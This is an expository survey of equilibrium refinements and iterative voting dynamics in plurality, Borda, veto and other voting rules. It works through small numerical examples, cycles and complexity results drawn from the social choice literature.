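Some voters may slightly dislike lying on a ballot. A truth-biased voter casts her truthful ballot unless another ballot gets her a winner she prefers. Formal models give her a bonus for truthfulness that is too small to outweigh any change of winner, so every equilibrium with truth bias is also an ordinary pure equilibrium.

In (*a*, *a*, *a*), voter 2 can return to her sincere vote for *b* without changing the winner, so she does. Voter 1 likewise returns to *a* from (*b*, *b*, *b*) and (*c*, *c*, *c*). The profiles (*a*, *b*, *b*) and (*a*, *c*, *c*) remain equilibria. In the first, only voter 3 is insincere, and she keeps voting for *b* because she needs that vote to stop *a*. In the second, only voter 2 is insincere, and she keeps voting for *c* for the same reason.

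Grandi, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Gibbard–Satterthwaite Games for k-Approval Voting Rules*, reach the same two profiles by restricting the players. The only players are voters who could gain by voting untruthfully when everyone else votes truthfully, and each chooses between her truthful ballot and some or all of her manipulations. In the example, voter 1 therefore always votes *a*, while voters 2 and 3 choose between *b* and *c*. Grandi and colleagues proved that such a game always has a pure equilibrium under plurality but may have none under 2-approval.

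Truth bias does not guarantee this. Suppose five voters have the rankings *abc*, *bca*, *bca*, *cab* and *cba*, ties are broken alphabetically, and everyone starts by voting truthfully.

| Votes for a, b, c | Winner | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 2 | b | the *cab* voter switches to a, which then wins a tie |
| 2, 2, 1 | a | the *cba* voter switches to b to keep a out |
| 2, 3, 0 | b | the *cab* voter can no longer help a, so she returns to c |
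| 1, 3, 1 | b | b no longer needs the *cba* voter, so she returns to c |

The votes are now truthful again, so the cycle can restart. No other profile is an equilibrium either. In any equilibrium with truth bias and a fixed tie-breaking order, each voter votes either truthfully or for the winner, and in every remaining profile of this kind, some voter would rather change their vote.

To see how much these requirements reduce the number of equilibria, Thompson, Lev and colleagues (2013), in *Empirical Analysis of Plurality Election Equilibria*, generated 1,000 plurality games with 10 voters, 5 candidates and random preferences, and counted the pure equilibria of each. Written out in full, one such game has almost 100 million payoffs, so they used a compact representation, which works because a voter's payoff depends only on her own ballot and the vote totals.

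| Requirement | Pure equilibria per game |
|---|---|
| None | over 1,000,000 |
| No dominated ballots | over 100,000 |
| Truth bias | 30 or fewer, with a median of 3 |

The figure of a million matches the 1,062,805 profiles, counted in the previous section, that have a lead of three or more votes. In the second row, each voter has four ballots instead of five because she cannot vote for her last choice, which reduces the 9.8 million profiles to 4¹⁰, or about a million. Truth bias is far more selective because it acts on every voter who is not pivotal, whichever candidate she supports. It left no pure equilibrium in 1.1% of the games.

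Even with few equilibria, only 4.4% of the games had a single possible outcome. The winners still tended to be good by several measures. Thompson and colleagues also studied voters who know only how likely other voters are to hold each ranking. In that setting, truth bias still ruled out unanimous votes that ignore everyone's preferences, but a close race between almost any two candidates remained possible.

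*A Local-Dominance Theory of Voting Equilibria* (Meir, Lev and Rosenschein, 2014) illustrates the weakness of truth bias with an example. Of 100 voters, 45 support *a*, 40 support *b* and 15 support *c*. A truth-biased voter with the ranking *cba* votes for *c* because she cannot change the winner alone, even though she would seem to have good reason to vote for *b*. If the truthful winner leads by two votes or more, truthful voting is an equilibrium under truth bias.

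### Staying at home

Voting takes time, and a voter who cannot affect the result may prefer to abstain. *Equilibria of Plurality Voting with Abstentions* (Desmedt and Elkind, 2018) assumes that each voter has a cost of voting that is smaller than the value of any improvement in the result. It also assumes that an election in which nobody votes is invalid, which every voter considers the worst outcome.

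Under these assumptions, and with the alphabetical tie-break, the three-voter example has exactly one equilibrium. Anyone who votes for a losing alternative could abstain and save the cost, so all the votes go to the winner. If the winner has two or more votes, one of its supporters could also abstain. So exactly one person votes, and she votes for her favourite. She cannot be voter 2 or 3, because voter 1 could then vote for *a*, which would win the tie. If only voter 1 votes, a single vote for *b* or *c* creates a tie that *a* wins, so the others abstain. Voters 2 and 3 could defeat *a* by both voting for *c*, but neither gains by voting if the other abstains. This is the only refinement in the table that selects the Condorcet loser.

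The assumption about empty elections matters. *Equilibria of Plurality Voting* (Elkind, Markakis and colleagues, 2014) treats an election without votes as a tie among all the candidates. In the example, *a* would then win without any votes, so voter 1 need not vote. But if nobody votes, voter 2 votes for *b*, which makes voter 1 vote for *a*. Voter 2's vote is now useless, so she abstains, and then voter 1 abstains too, so no profile is stable. In general, Elkind and colleagues found that no equilibrium exists if the candidate who comes first in the tie-breaking order is the favourite of some but not all voters. If an empty election is instead everyone's worst outcome, that candidate is the only possible winner whenever at least one voter ranks it first.

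Truth bias and costly voting can lead to opposite results. In an example by Elkind and colleagues, everyone ranks *a* last, one voter prefers *b* to *c* and three prefer *c* to *b*. With truth bias, everyone votes truthfully and *c* wins three to one. With costly voting, only the supporter of *b* votes and *b* wins, because a vote from any one of the other three would only create a tie, which is broken in favour of *b*.

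If a random draw breaks ties, a candidate can win outright in equilibrium only if every voter ranks it first. The other equilibria are exact ties in which everybody votes and every voter prefers the draw to an outright win by any tied candidate other than her own. In the three-voter example, the truthful profile is the only equilibrium if each voter values her second choice at no more than half as much as her favourite. Otherwise there is none. Elkind and colleagues point out that such exact ties are rare in large elections, whereas truth-biased voters usually do have an equilibrium, because one candidate usually has a clear lead.

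### Agreements among voters

A strong equilibrium is a ballot profile in which no group of voters can elect a winner they all prefer by changing their ballots together. A group can be a single voter, so every strong equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium.

In the example, (*a*, *a*, *a*) is not a strong equilibrium, because voters 2 and 3 both prefer *c* to *a* and can elect *c* by voting for it. Voters 1 and 3 both prefer *c* to *b* and can do the same from (*b*, *b*, *b*) and (*a*, *b*, *b*), so these are not strong either. The other two equilibria, (*a*, *c*, *c*) and (*c*, *c*, *c*), are strong, because only voter 1 prefers *a* to *c*, only voter 2 prefers *b* to *c*, and neither can elect their preferred candidate alone. Both elect the Condorcet winner, *c*. In (*c*, *c*, *c*), however, voter 1 casts a dominated ballot, so (*a*, *c*, *c*) is the only one of the five original equilibria that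 is both strong and free of dominated ballots.

Sertel and Sanver (2004), in *Strong equilibrium outcomes of voting games are the generalized Condorcet winners*, proved a general result for rules that treat all voters alike and elect any alternative that more than half of the ballots rank first. With an odd number of voters, the winners in strong equilibria are exactly the Condorcet winners. With an even number, every alternative that strictly beats each rival in pairwise comparison wins in some strong equilibrium, and no alternative that loses a pairwise comparison does.

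The reasoning for an odd number of voters with strict rankings is short.

1. Suppose *x* is the Condorcet winner and everyone puts it first. For any other alternative *y*, those who prefer *y* to *x* are a minority. If they change their ballots, a majority still puts *x* first, so *x* wins.
2. Suppose *x* is not the Condorcet winner. Then a majority prefers some *y* to *x*. Whatever ballots elect *x*, the members of that majority can all put *y* first and elect it.

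Plurality, plurality with a runoff and the single transferable vote qualify, with any fixed tie-breaking order. Borda does not, since an alternative that most ballots put first can lose. With three ballots *abc* and two *bca*, for example, *b* beats *a* by 7 points to 6. Sertel and Sanver note that the result also holds for a rule that elects the alternative most ballots put last, since voters can reverse their ballots.

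Sertel and Sanver took their motivation from a classroom election. Rowland Hill had pupils elect a committee by standing beside the boy they liked best. Boys whose favourite had more supporters than he needed moved to help another candidate, and supporters of candidates with no chance moved to their next choice. Sertel and Sanver argue that if a small group filled a single place this way, the voters could stop moving only at a strong equilibrium of plurality voting.

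Coalitions might keep deviating forever. With the rankings *abc*, *bca* and *cab*, there is no Condorcet winner and no strong equilibrium. If *a* wins, voters 2 and 3 can elect *c*, which both prefer. If *c* wins, voters 1 and 2 can elect *b*, and if *b* wins, voters 1 and 3 can elect *a*. Sertel and Sanver show that some alternative is always safe from objections if an objection needs more than a fraction (*m* − 1)/*m* of the voters, where *m* is the number of alternatives. With three voters and three alternatives, an objection would need all three voters.

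Some such agreements would not last. Suppose the votes are (*a*, *c*, *c*) and voters 1 and 2 agree to elect *b* instead. Once voter 2 switches to *b*, voter 1 does better by still voting for *a*, because the three-way tie then elects her favourite. A coalition-proof equilibrium only has to withstand agreements that no member or smaller group would want to break, and (*a*, *c*, *c*) is coalition-proof but not strong.

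Strong equilibrium also assumes that groups of any size can make an agreement. If only groups of up to *k* voters can do so, a lead of 2*k* + 1 votes makes any plurality profile stable, since *k* voters who switch from the winner to a rival reduce the winner's lead over that rival by 2*k*. For *k* = 1 this is the lead of three votes from the previous section, and most of the unwanted equilibria return. *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* (2025) develops a concept of this kind for players with private information and suggests applying it to partly informed voters. With such voters, a strong equilibrium may not exist even when there are only two opposed types.

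### Voters who allow for surprises

The refinements so far assume that a voter knows exactly how the others will vote. If she is slightly unsure, she might be pivotal, which gives her a reason to choose one vote over another.

Reinhard Selten's trembling-hand equilibrium, from 1975, allows for a small chance of error. *Trembling Hand Equilibria of Plurality Voting* (Obraztsova, Rabinovich and colleagues, 2016) adapts it to plurality. A profile is an equilibrium if every voter's ballot remains a best response, for all sufficiently small ε, when each of the other ballots independently changes into a vote for any given other candidate with probability ε. A voter who can already improve the result ignores the errors because they are so unlikely. A voter who cannot do so considers the smallest number of errors that would make her pivotal, because larger numbers are far less likely.

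The profile (*b*, *b*, *b*) fails because of voter 1. If one of the other votes changes to *a* or *c*, she can elect *a* by voting for it, while her vote for *b* would elect *b*. No error by the others makes *b* the better vote for her. The same reasoning removes the other unanimous profiles. The profiles (*a*, *b*, *b*) and (*a*, *c*, *c*) survive because voters 2 and 3 are pivotal and would get *a* by switching, and *a* is voter 1's best ballot whatever the others do.

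In the 100-voter example, a supporter of *c* with the ranking *cba* faces 45 votes for *a*, 40 for *b* and 14 for *c* from the other voters. If a random draw breaks ties, her vote for *b* affects the result when just two votes change from *a* to *b*, because it turns a 43–42 defeat for *b* into a tie. A vote for *c* could affect the result only if at least nineteen votes changed. So for small ε she votes for *b*, which truth bias could not make her do.

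Obraztsova and colleagues found that with an even number of voters, everyone can vote for the same candidate in equilibrium only if all of them rank it first. But if a majority prefers one candidate to another, and at least three voters prefer the other, then the first wins in some equilibrium with the second as its only rival. In a large election, almost any candidate except a Condorcet loser can therefore win. In some elections no equilibrium survives the refinement, as in their example with nine voters and six candidates.

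Trembling-hand equilibrium does not always produce the two-candidate race that Duverger's law predicts. The law holds that plurality voting favours two parties. Obraztsova and colleagues describe an election with six *abc* voters, four *bac* voters and four *cab* voters, who value their first, second and third choices at 4, 2 and 1. Truthful voting is a trembling-hand equilibrium in this election, and it leaves *b* and *c* tied for second place. Matthias Messner and Mattias Polborn obtained a strict two-candidate result, but they also assumed that voters can coordinate. Weigel and colleagues examine what happens when all voters apply trembling-hand reasoning at once, in which case the votes may settle down or cycle.

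Meir, Lev and Rosenschein object that people are bad at estimating probabilities, and that a theory based on expected utility requires more information than voters' rankings of the candidates. They raise the same objections to an influential model by Roger Myerson and Robert Weber, in which voters consider how likely a near-tie is between each pair of candidates. An equilibrium always exists in that model, but the proof does not show how voters could find it.

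Meir and colleagues' alternative, local dominance, uses no probabilities. A voter starts from expected scores, for example from a poll, and considers every result within some margin of them possible. She rejects a ballot if another would serve her at least as well in every possible result and better in some. In equilibrium, nobody casts a ballot she would reject. Meir and colleagues proved that such equilibria exist under plurality for a broad class of rules for deciding which results are possible.

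The *cba* voter's choice in the 100-voter example depends on the margin. If she thinks each score could be off by up to one vote, she is sure *a* will win and has no reason to switch from *c*. If each could be off by up to three, *a* and *b* might tie but *c* has no chance, so voting for *b* is better. If each could be off by up to fifteen, *c* might win too, and she can reasonably keep voting for *c*.

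Under local dominance, profiles that are not Nash equilibria can also be stable. Suppose each voter in the three-voter example thinks that one of the other two votes may not be what she expects. Voter 1 always votes for *a*. Voter 2 can reject only *a*. If she expects votes for *a* and *c*, a vote for *c* is better if she is right, but a vote for *b* is better if the expected vote for *c* turns out to be for *b*. Voter 3 likewise rejects only *a*. The truthful profile is therefore stable, as are (*a*, *c*, *b*), (*a*, *b*, *b*) and (*a*, *c*, *c*). Voters 2 and 3 may each keep hoping that the other will give way, and as long as they do, *a* wins.

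### Voting in turn

Voters can also resolve the standoff by voting publicly, one after another. A strategy then specifies a ballot for every possible sequence of earlier votes. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a combination of strategies that remains a Nash equilibrium after any such sequence, which excludes threats that a voter would not carry out. Working backwards from the last voter always finds one.

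Suppose voters 1, 2 and 3 vote in that order. If voter 1 votes for *a*, voter 2 votes for *b*, and voter 3 must also vote for *b* to stop *a* from winning. If voter 1 votes for *b*, voter 2 does too, and *b* wins. If voter 1 votes for *c*, voter 3 can give *c* a majority whatever voter 2 does. Voter 1 prefers *c* to *b*, so she votes for *c*, although that vote is dominated when everyone votes at once. The winner is *c* in five of the six possible voting orders. It is *b* only in the order 2, 3, 1, because voter 3 must then vote for *b* to stop voter 1 from electing *a*.

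Desmedt and Elkind studied sequential voting with a small cost of voting. With two candidates, the majority's favourite always wins. With three or more, a voter may abstain for strategic reasons or even vote for the candidate she likes least.

### How hard the equilibria are to find

Without refinements, finding a pure equilibrium of a plurality election is trivial because any unanimous profile is one. Refinements can make the search hard, and many of the resulting problems are NP-complete. This means a computer can quickly check a proposed equilibrium, but no known method always finds one, or rules one out, in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the election.

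Elkind and colleagues asked whether an equilibrium exists at all for voters who abstain or vote truthfully when they are not pivotal.

| Voters | Fixed tie-breaking order | Random tie-breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer to abstain | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Prefer to be truthful | NP-complete | NP-complete |

When voters can abstain and a fixed order breaks ties, the problem is easy because at most one person votes in equilibrium, so it is enough to check each candidate in turn. When ties are broken randomly, the hard part is finding a set of candidates that divides the voters into equal groups of supporters.

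Those hardness results rest on complicated combinations of rankings. Elkind, Markakis and colleagues (2016) studied two simpler cases in *Complexity of Finding Equilibria of Plurality Voting Under Structured Preferences*. In the first, voters' preferences are single-peaked, declining on either side of a favourite as in Black's model. In the second, they are single-crossing, meaning that the voters can be lined up so that, for any two candidates, everyone who prefers one stands to one side of everyone who prefers the other. Almost all the problems can then be solved in polynomial time, given a mild assumption about how voters feel about ties. With single-crossing preferences, for instance, each candidate's supporters in a tied equilibrium form an unbroken stretch of the line, so the search reduces to finding a path through a small graph.

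For trembling-hand equilibria, Obraztsova and colleagues found that a voter can compute her best response in polynomial time for almost all utilities, without knowing the others' preferences. But deciding whether a given candidate can be among the winners in some such equilibrium is NP-hard.

Sequential voting appears to be harder still. Working backwards is slow because a strategy must cover every possible sequence of earlier votes, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with the number of voters. *Subgame-Perfect Nash Equilibria of Plurality Voting with Abstention* (2026) proves a PSPACE-completeness result for elections that restrict which ballots each voter can cast. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and its hardest problems are at least as hard as any in NP.

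## Whether successive deviations end at an equilibrium

In iterative voting, voters can revise their ballots after seeing the result. They start from some ballot profile, often the truthful one, and make profitable deviations one at a time, seeing the new result after each, until nobody can gain. Each deviation follows an arrow of the deviation graph, so the process can end only at a pure Nash equilibrium. *Iterative Voting* (Meir, 2017) gives the examples of committees that hold straw votes and online polls such as Doodle's, where people can log in again and change their answers.

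Under plurality, a voter in this process needs to know only her own ranking and the current totals, and she acts as if every round were the last. Meir defends this short-sightedness by arguing that a voter doesn't know the others' rankings or who will move next, so she can't forecast reliably. If the process always ended, the starting profile and the order of moves would together determine which of the many equilibria the voters reach. But the three-voter example contains two cycles, so voters who take any profitable deviation may keep deviating forever.

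### Direct replies under plurality

In 2010 Meir and colleagues proved that under plurality, with equal votes and a fixed tie-breaking order, successive deviations always end if every voter makes her best direct reply, which is a vote for her favourite among the alternatives she can make win. In 2016 they extended the theorem to all direct replies, not only the best ones. With *m* alternatives and *n* voters, the process ends within *m*²*n*² steps, whatever the initial votes and the order in which voters move.

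The proof depends on what happens to a losing alternative after a voter abandons it. Suppose *w* is winning, and a voter switches from the losing alternative *a* to *b*, making *b* the winner. We count an advantage in the tie-breaking order as a small fraction of a vote, so that no two alternatives are ever tied.

1. Before the move *w* was ahead of *a*, and *a* has now lost a vote. If somebody gave that vote back, *a* would still be behind the strength that *w* had.
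2. The new winner, *b*, is also at least as strong as *w* was. A voter who tries to elect *a* can take a vote away from only one of the two, and the other still beats *a*.
3. Later direct replies preserve this barrier, because each of them gives a vote to the new winner. There are always either two alternatives at least as strong as *w* was, or one that is stronger by a full vote.

So *a* can never win again, and since a direct reply always goes to the new winner, *a* never gains another vote.

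Once a voter has abandoned a losing alternative in this way, nobody joins it, so at most *n* voters can leave it. This allows at most *mn* such departures. In every other direct reply, a voter leaves the current winner for an alternative she ranks higher, so she can make at most *m* − 1 of these moves before she next abandons a losing alternative. The total number of moves is therefore below *m*²*n*². Counting each voter's upward moves separately gives a smaller bound, *m*²*n*. In the three-voter example, *m*²*n*² is 81, while the longest path of direct replies has six steps.

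Reyhani and Wilson lowered the bound to *m* + (*m* − 1)*n* for voters who always choose their best direct reply. The bound is of order *mn* because each voter moves at most *m* times. If a voter's best direct reply is *b*, then every alternative she prefers to *b* would have lost even with her vote, and by the reasoning above she can never make it win later. After her first move, she can therefore only move down her ranking.

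When voters start from the truthful profile, each begins at the top of her ranking, so even her first move takes her down it, and she makes at most *m* − 1 moves. If voters make best replies, nobody ever leaves a current winner. Meir and colleagues state that this holds for all direct replies, but it does not. Suppose *a*, *b* and *c* have two votes each, *d* has one, from a voter with the ranking *dcba*, and *a* wins the tie. She may elect *b* by switching to it, which is a direct reply but not a best reply, because she could have elected *c* instead. She can then leave the winner *b* and elect *c*.

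Best direct replies are unique, so if the order of moves is fixed, a computer can work out the final winner from the voters' rankings. Meir and colleagues proposed this as a voting rule, Iterative Plurality. It always returns the winner of an equilibrium of the plurality game, but by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem voters can manipulate it. In the three-voter example, suppose voter 2 has the first chance to move. With truthful rankings, her vote moves from *b* to *c*, and *c* wins. If she submits *bac* instead of her true ranking *bca*, the computer leaves her vote on *b*, because she appears to prefer *a* to *c*. It then moves voter 3's vote to *b* to stop *a*, and voter 2 gets her favourite.

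### Why indirect replies can cycle

The proof fails if replies can be indirect, even if they are best responses. In the cycles of the three-voter example, voter 1's indirect moves lower the winner's total from two votes to one, so alternatives that could no longer win can win again. If she voted for *a* directly, *a* would have two votes and those alternatives still could not win.

Successive deviations can fail to end at an equilibrium even when all voters start by voting truthfully. In an example by Meir and colleagues, six fixed ballots give *a*, *b* and *c* two votes each. Voters 1 and 3 have the ranking *dabc*, voter 2 has *cbad*, and ties go to the alphabetically first alternative.

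| Votes of 1, 2, 3 | Totals for a, b, c, d | Winner | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| (d,c,d) | 2, 2, 3, 2 | c | voter 1 to b |
| (b,c,d) | 2, 3, 3, 1 | b | voter 3 to a |
| (b,c,a) | 3, 3, 3, 0 | a | voter 2 to b |
| (b,b,a) | 3, 4, 2, 0 | b | voter 1 to c |
| (c,b,a) | 3, 3, 3, 0 | a | voter 2 to c |
| (c,c,a) | 3, 2, 4, 0 | c | voter 1 to b |

The last move leads back to the third row. Voter 1's moves within the cycle elect *a*, so they are best responses, but they are not direct. Her opening move is direct, but it is not a best response because voting for *a* would have elected *a* immediately.

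### Weighted votes

The theorem also requires votes of equal weight. In the weighted election with a six-move cycle, described in the section on the graph of strategy profiles, each voter could choose from only two or three ballots. If every voter can choose any of the four ballots, each of the same six moves is the mover's best direct reply. The cycle starts from the truthful profile, in which voters 1, 2 and 3, with weights 1, 2 and 3, vote for *c*, *b* and *a*.

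The proof for equal votes fails at the first move. Voter 1 abandons the losing candidate *c*, which drops from three votes to two. With equal votes, no voter could make *c* win after that. But voter 2 has a weight of 2, so her switch to *c* raises it to four votes, and *c* wins the tie with *d*.

With two weighted voters and any number of fixed ballots, the process ends within 2*m* steps if the voters use direct replies or start truthfully. After the first move, the voter who just moved supports the current winner. The other voter can gain only by electing another candidate, who must then be ahead of that winner, so the winning total goes up at every step.

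Meir and colleagues conjecture that with three or more weighted voters, some path of direct replies always leads to an equilibrium. They also suspect that no restriction on ballots guarantees that the moves end regardless of their order, since any such restriction would have to rely on indirect replies.

With weighted votes and random tie-breaking, there may be no equilibrium. Meir and colleagues give an example without one, in which *b* already has one vote and *c* has three. Voter 1 has weight 5 and ranking *abc*, and voter 2 has weight 3 and ranking *bca*.

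| | Voter 2: a | Voter 2: b | Voter 2: c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Voter 1: a** | a | a | c |
| **Voter 1: b** | b | b | b and c tie |
| **Voter 1: c** | c | c | c |

Whenever *a* wins, voter 2 can elect *c* instead. If voter 1 votes for *a* and *c* wins, she can switch to *b*, which replaces a certain win for *c*, her worst alternative, with a tie. Voter 2 then breaks the tie by switching to *b*, her favourite, and voter 1 responds by electing *a*. The remaining profiles are not equilibria either, because voter 1 can improve the result for herself in each of them.

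### Other ways of breaking ties

When votes have equal weight again but a fair draw breaks ties, the voters need utilities. For any utilities that fit the rankings, a sequence of best replies still ends if it starts from the truthful profile. It can cycle from other profiles, as Meir and colleagues show with an example of three voters and four alternatives in which each voter ranks *x* second.

| | a | b | c | x |
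|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Voter 1** | 7 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| **Voter 2** | 0 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| **Voter 3** | 3 | 0 | 7 | 4 |

The cycle has six moves, and each is the only profitable one open to the voter who makes it.

| Votes of 1, 2, 3 | Result | Next move |
|---|---|---|
| (a,b,x) | a, b and x tie | voter 2 to x |
| (a,x,x) | x | voter 3 to c |
| (a,x,c) | a, c and x tie | voter 1 to x |
| (x,x,c) | x | voter 2 to b |
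| (x,b,c) | b, c and x tie | voter 3 to x |
| (x,b,x) | x | voter 1 to a |

The initial tie is worth 11/3 to voter 2, because her worst alternative, *a*, might win. She prefers a certain win for *x*, which is worth 4. But once *x* wins outright, voter 3 can create a tie between *a*, *c* and *x*, which is worth 14/3 to her because it excludes her worst alternative, *b*.

At (*a*, *x*, *c*), however, voter 2 would also like to move, because the tie is worth only 7/3 to her. If she moves before voter 1, her best reply is to return to *b*. Everyone then votes truthfully, and *a*, *b* and *c* tie, which is worth 10/3 to each voter. No voter can gain by changing only their own vote, so the process ends.

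Meir and colleagues proved that, under plurality with equal votes and random tie-breaking, some path of direct replies leads from every profile to an equilibrium. They ignore the alternatives that can no longer win and look for a path along which more and more voters return to their favourites among those that remain. When all of them have done so, the profile is the truthful one for a smaller election, and best replies from a truthful profile are known to end.

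Cautious voters, who move only when the new lottery stochastically dominates the old one (as defined in the section on profitable deviations), make none of the six moves above, so these cycles do not arise. Reyhani and Wilson proved that best direct replies of this kind always end, whatever the starting profile. Meir and colleagues suggested the simpler remedy of drawing a tie-breaking order at random and announcing it before voting starts. The theorem for fixed orders then applies, and no alternative has an advantage before the draw.

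Successive deviations may never end if ties are broken by a deterministic rule that does not follow a single order. Lev and Rosenschein showed in *Convergence of iterative voting* (2012) that every scoring rule, including plurality, has some tie-breaking rule under which this can happen. For example, suppose two voters with the rankings *abcd* and *dcba* vote by plurality, and ties are broken for *a* over *d*, *d* over *b*, *b* over *c* and *c* over *a*. Truthful votes for *a* and *d* elect *a*. Voter 2 switches to *c*, voter 1 to *b*, voter 2 to *d* and voter 1 back to *a*. Each switch elects the voter's new choice, which that voter prefers to the previous winner, and the last switch restores the truthful votes.

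Every move in it is a best direct reply, and the game has no equilibrium. Whatever the other voter does, voter 1 can elect one of her two favourites, *a* or *b*, and voter 2 can elect one of hers, *c* or *d*. So whichever alternative wins, one of the two voters wants to change her ballot.

### Borda, veto and other rules

Cycles are much easier to find under Borda than under plurality, because a ranking ballot gives a voter more ways to lower the current winner's score. Reyhani and Wilson give an example of a cycle with only two voters, whose rankings are *abc* and *bca*. The voters start from the truthful profile, and ties are broken alphabetically.

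| Ballots | Points for a, b, c | Winner | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| (abc, bca) | 2, 3, 1 | b | voter 1 to acb |
| (acb, bca) | 2, 2, 2 | a | voter 2 to cba |
| (acb, cba) | 2, 1, 3 | c | voter 1 to abc |
| (abc, cba) | 2, 2, 2 | a | voter 2 to bca |

The deviations never end, because this game also has no pure equilibrium. Whatever ballot voter 2 submits, voter 1 can elect *a* by ranking it first and ranking last whichever of *b* and *c* is higher on voter 2's ballot. Whatever ballot voter 1 submits, voter 2 can defeat *a* by ranking it last and ranking first whichever of *b* and *c* is higher on voter 1's ballot. Voter 1 likes *a* best and voter 2 likes it least, so at any pair of ballots one of them has a profitable deviation.

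The same holds for Reyhani and Wilson's example under 2-approval, where the rankings are *acdb* and *dbca*. Voter 1 can always elect *a* by approving it together with an alternative that voter 2 does not approve. Voter 2 can always stop *a* by approving the other alternative that voter 1 approves. The two-voter counterexamples therefore have no equilibrium for successive deviations to reach.

With more voters, a Borda election can have both cycles and reachable equilibria, and the order of moves determines which occurs. Reyhani and Wilson give an example with the rankings *acb*, *acb*, *cab* and *cba*. From the truthful profile, four deviations lead to the ballots *abc*, *abc*, *cba* and *bca*, which elect *b*. If the third voter moves next, she returns to her true ranking, *cab*, which elects *a*, and no voter can then gain by deviating. If the first voter moves instead, she also elects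 *a*, by submitting *acb*, but the fourth voter can then elect *c*. These two voters can continue in a cycle for as long as the third voter does not move.

Under veto, the natural direct reply is to veto the current winner. As under plurality, these replies end at an equilibrium, and Reyhani and Wilson proved that they do so within *mn* steps from any profile. They first show that the set of alternatives that one more reply could elect never shrinks. After her first move, a voter is vetoing an alternative that was winning when she vetoed it, so that alternative wins again if she lifts the veto. She lifts it only if she prefers that alternative to the current winner, which she vetoes instead. Each move after her first therefore puts her veto on an alternative she likes less, which can happen at most *m* − 1 times.

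Reyhani and Wilson also constructed cycles for every other scoring rule with three alternatives. Two voters are enough for rules between plurality and Borda, and their examples for rules between Borda and veto use four.

Best responses can also cycle under rules that don't award points. In *Convergence and Quality of Iterative Voting Under Non-Scoring Rules*, Koolyk, Lev and Rosenschein found that this happens under all the main ones, including Copeland, which elects the alternative with the best record of pairwise majority wins; maximin, which elects the alternative whose worst pairwise result is best; and the single transferable vote (STV), which repeatedly eliminates the alternative with the fewest first places.

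Under very few voting rules does every sequence of profitable deviations end. Two that have this property are dictatorship and the direct kingmaker rule, described by Meir, in which one voter names another voter, whose choice then wins. A voter other than the kingmaker can change the result only while she is the one named, and each time she does, she switches to a candidate she ranks higher, so she can make at most *m* − 1 moves. The kingmaker cannot form a cycle alone.

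The table summarises the results. The third column shows whether some restriction on the voters' replies guarantees that the process ends, whatever the order of moves. The last column shows whether every profile has at least one path to an equilibrium.

| Rule | Any profitable deviations | Restricted replies | A path always exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictatorship, direct kingmaker | always end | always end | yes |
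| Plurality, fixed order | can cycle | direct replies end | yes |
| Plurality, random draw | can cycle | best replies end from the truthful profile, but no restriction works from every profile | yes |
| Weighted plurality, fixed order | can cycle | direct replies can cycle with three voters | unknown |
| Veto | can cycle | vetoing the winner ends | yes |
| Approval voting (approve any number) | can cycle | a restriction exists | yes |
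| *k*-approval, *k* from 2 to *m* − 2 | can cycle | no restriction works | no |
| Borda | can cycle | no restriction works | no |
| Copeland, maximin, STV | can cycle | best responses can cycle | unknown |

The entries marked "unknown" were open when Meir and colleagues and Meir surveyed the field in 2016 and 2017.

### Why simulations usually end

Meir reports that computer simulations of iterative voting almost never cycle, although these theorems might suggest that they often would. Meir and colleagues think weak acyclicity explains much of the gap. A theorem that guarantees convergence for every order of moves must hold even for the worst order, whereas a simulation usually picks the next voter at random. If every profile has a path to an equilibrium, a random process will eventually follow one.

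The three-voter example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose that at each step every available arrow is equally likely. The four profiles of the first cycle have 2, 3, 2 and 3 outgoing arrows, and only one arrow at each stays on the cycle. The probability of completing one lap is therefore

$$\frac12 \cdot \frac13 \cdot \frac12 \cdot \frac13 = \frac{1}{36},$$

and the probability of completing two is 1 in 1,296.

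Two-voter Borda elections like the one above have no equilibrium, so weak acyclicity cannot be the explanation for them. But the known counterexamples to weak acyclicity under Borda and *k*-approval have only two voters, and Meir and colleagues suggest that elections with more voters may well be weakly acyclic under these rules.

Near-ties are rare in large electorates, so the starting profile is usually already an equilibrium. Simulations count these cases as converged even though no voter has changed their vote. High convergence rates in large simulated elections are therefore little evidence of what happens when voters do have reason to deviate. The theorems matter most for small groups, where near-ties are more common.

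### When everyone moves at once

All the positive results so far require voters to move one at a time. In the three-voter example, if voters 2 and 3 both leave the truthful profile at the same time, their changes cancel out and *a* still wins. Each then has the same reason to move as before, so they switch back, and they can go on exchanging ballots forever. Meir and colleagues give a similar example with two voters and two fixed ballots, in which the voters start truthfully and use best direct replies.

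Polls create this situation in real elections, because everyone reads the same figures before deciding. Weigel and colleagues modelled a fixed electorate that responds to a series of polls. Each voter subtracts her own ballot from the published totals and chooses her best response under the trembling-hand beliefs described in the previous section. A fair draw breaks ties, so the model uses utilities.

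One round of revision is provably enough if the voters start truthfully and each of the two leading candidates is at least four votes ahead of every other candidate. Everyone then votes for whichever leader she prefers, and nobody wants to change her vote again. The result is the same as a sincere runoff between the two leaders, although no rule eliminates the other candidates.

The number four comes from counting the errors needed for a voter's ballot to matter. If the runner-up leads every lower candidate by four votes, that lead is still at least three after the voter subtracts her own ballot. When the leaders are *d* votes apart, about *d*/2 ballots must move from one to the other to bring them level. The same number of errors leaves every lower candidate at least two votes short of the top, so her ballot can't close the gap. Her vote is therefore most likely to matter in the race between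 the leaders. In the election with 45 votes for *a*, 40 for *b* and 15 for *c*, the runner-up is 25 votes ahead of *c*, so every supporter of *c* moves to *a* or *b* after one poll. If they all have the ranking *cba*, *b* wins by 55 to 45.

With three candidates, a lead of two is enough, and a lead of one is enough if the gap between the two leaders is an even number. These conditions are not necessary. Weigel and colleagues give an example with four *abc* voters, three *bac* voters and two *cba* voters, in which the *bac* voters like *a* almost as much as *b*. The first poll shows 4, 3 and 2 votes for *a*, *b* and *c*.

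1. The supporters of *c* rally behind *b*. At the same time the supporters of *b*, who see *c* close behind, move to *a*. The next poll shows 7, 2 and 0.
2. With *c* out of the race, the supporters of *b* return to her. The totals are now 4, 5 and 0, and nobody wants to move.

The candidate *b* wins after all of her own supporters had deserted her.

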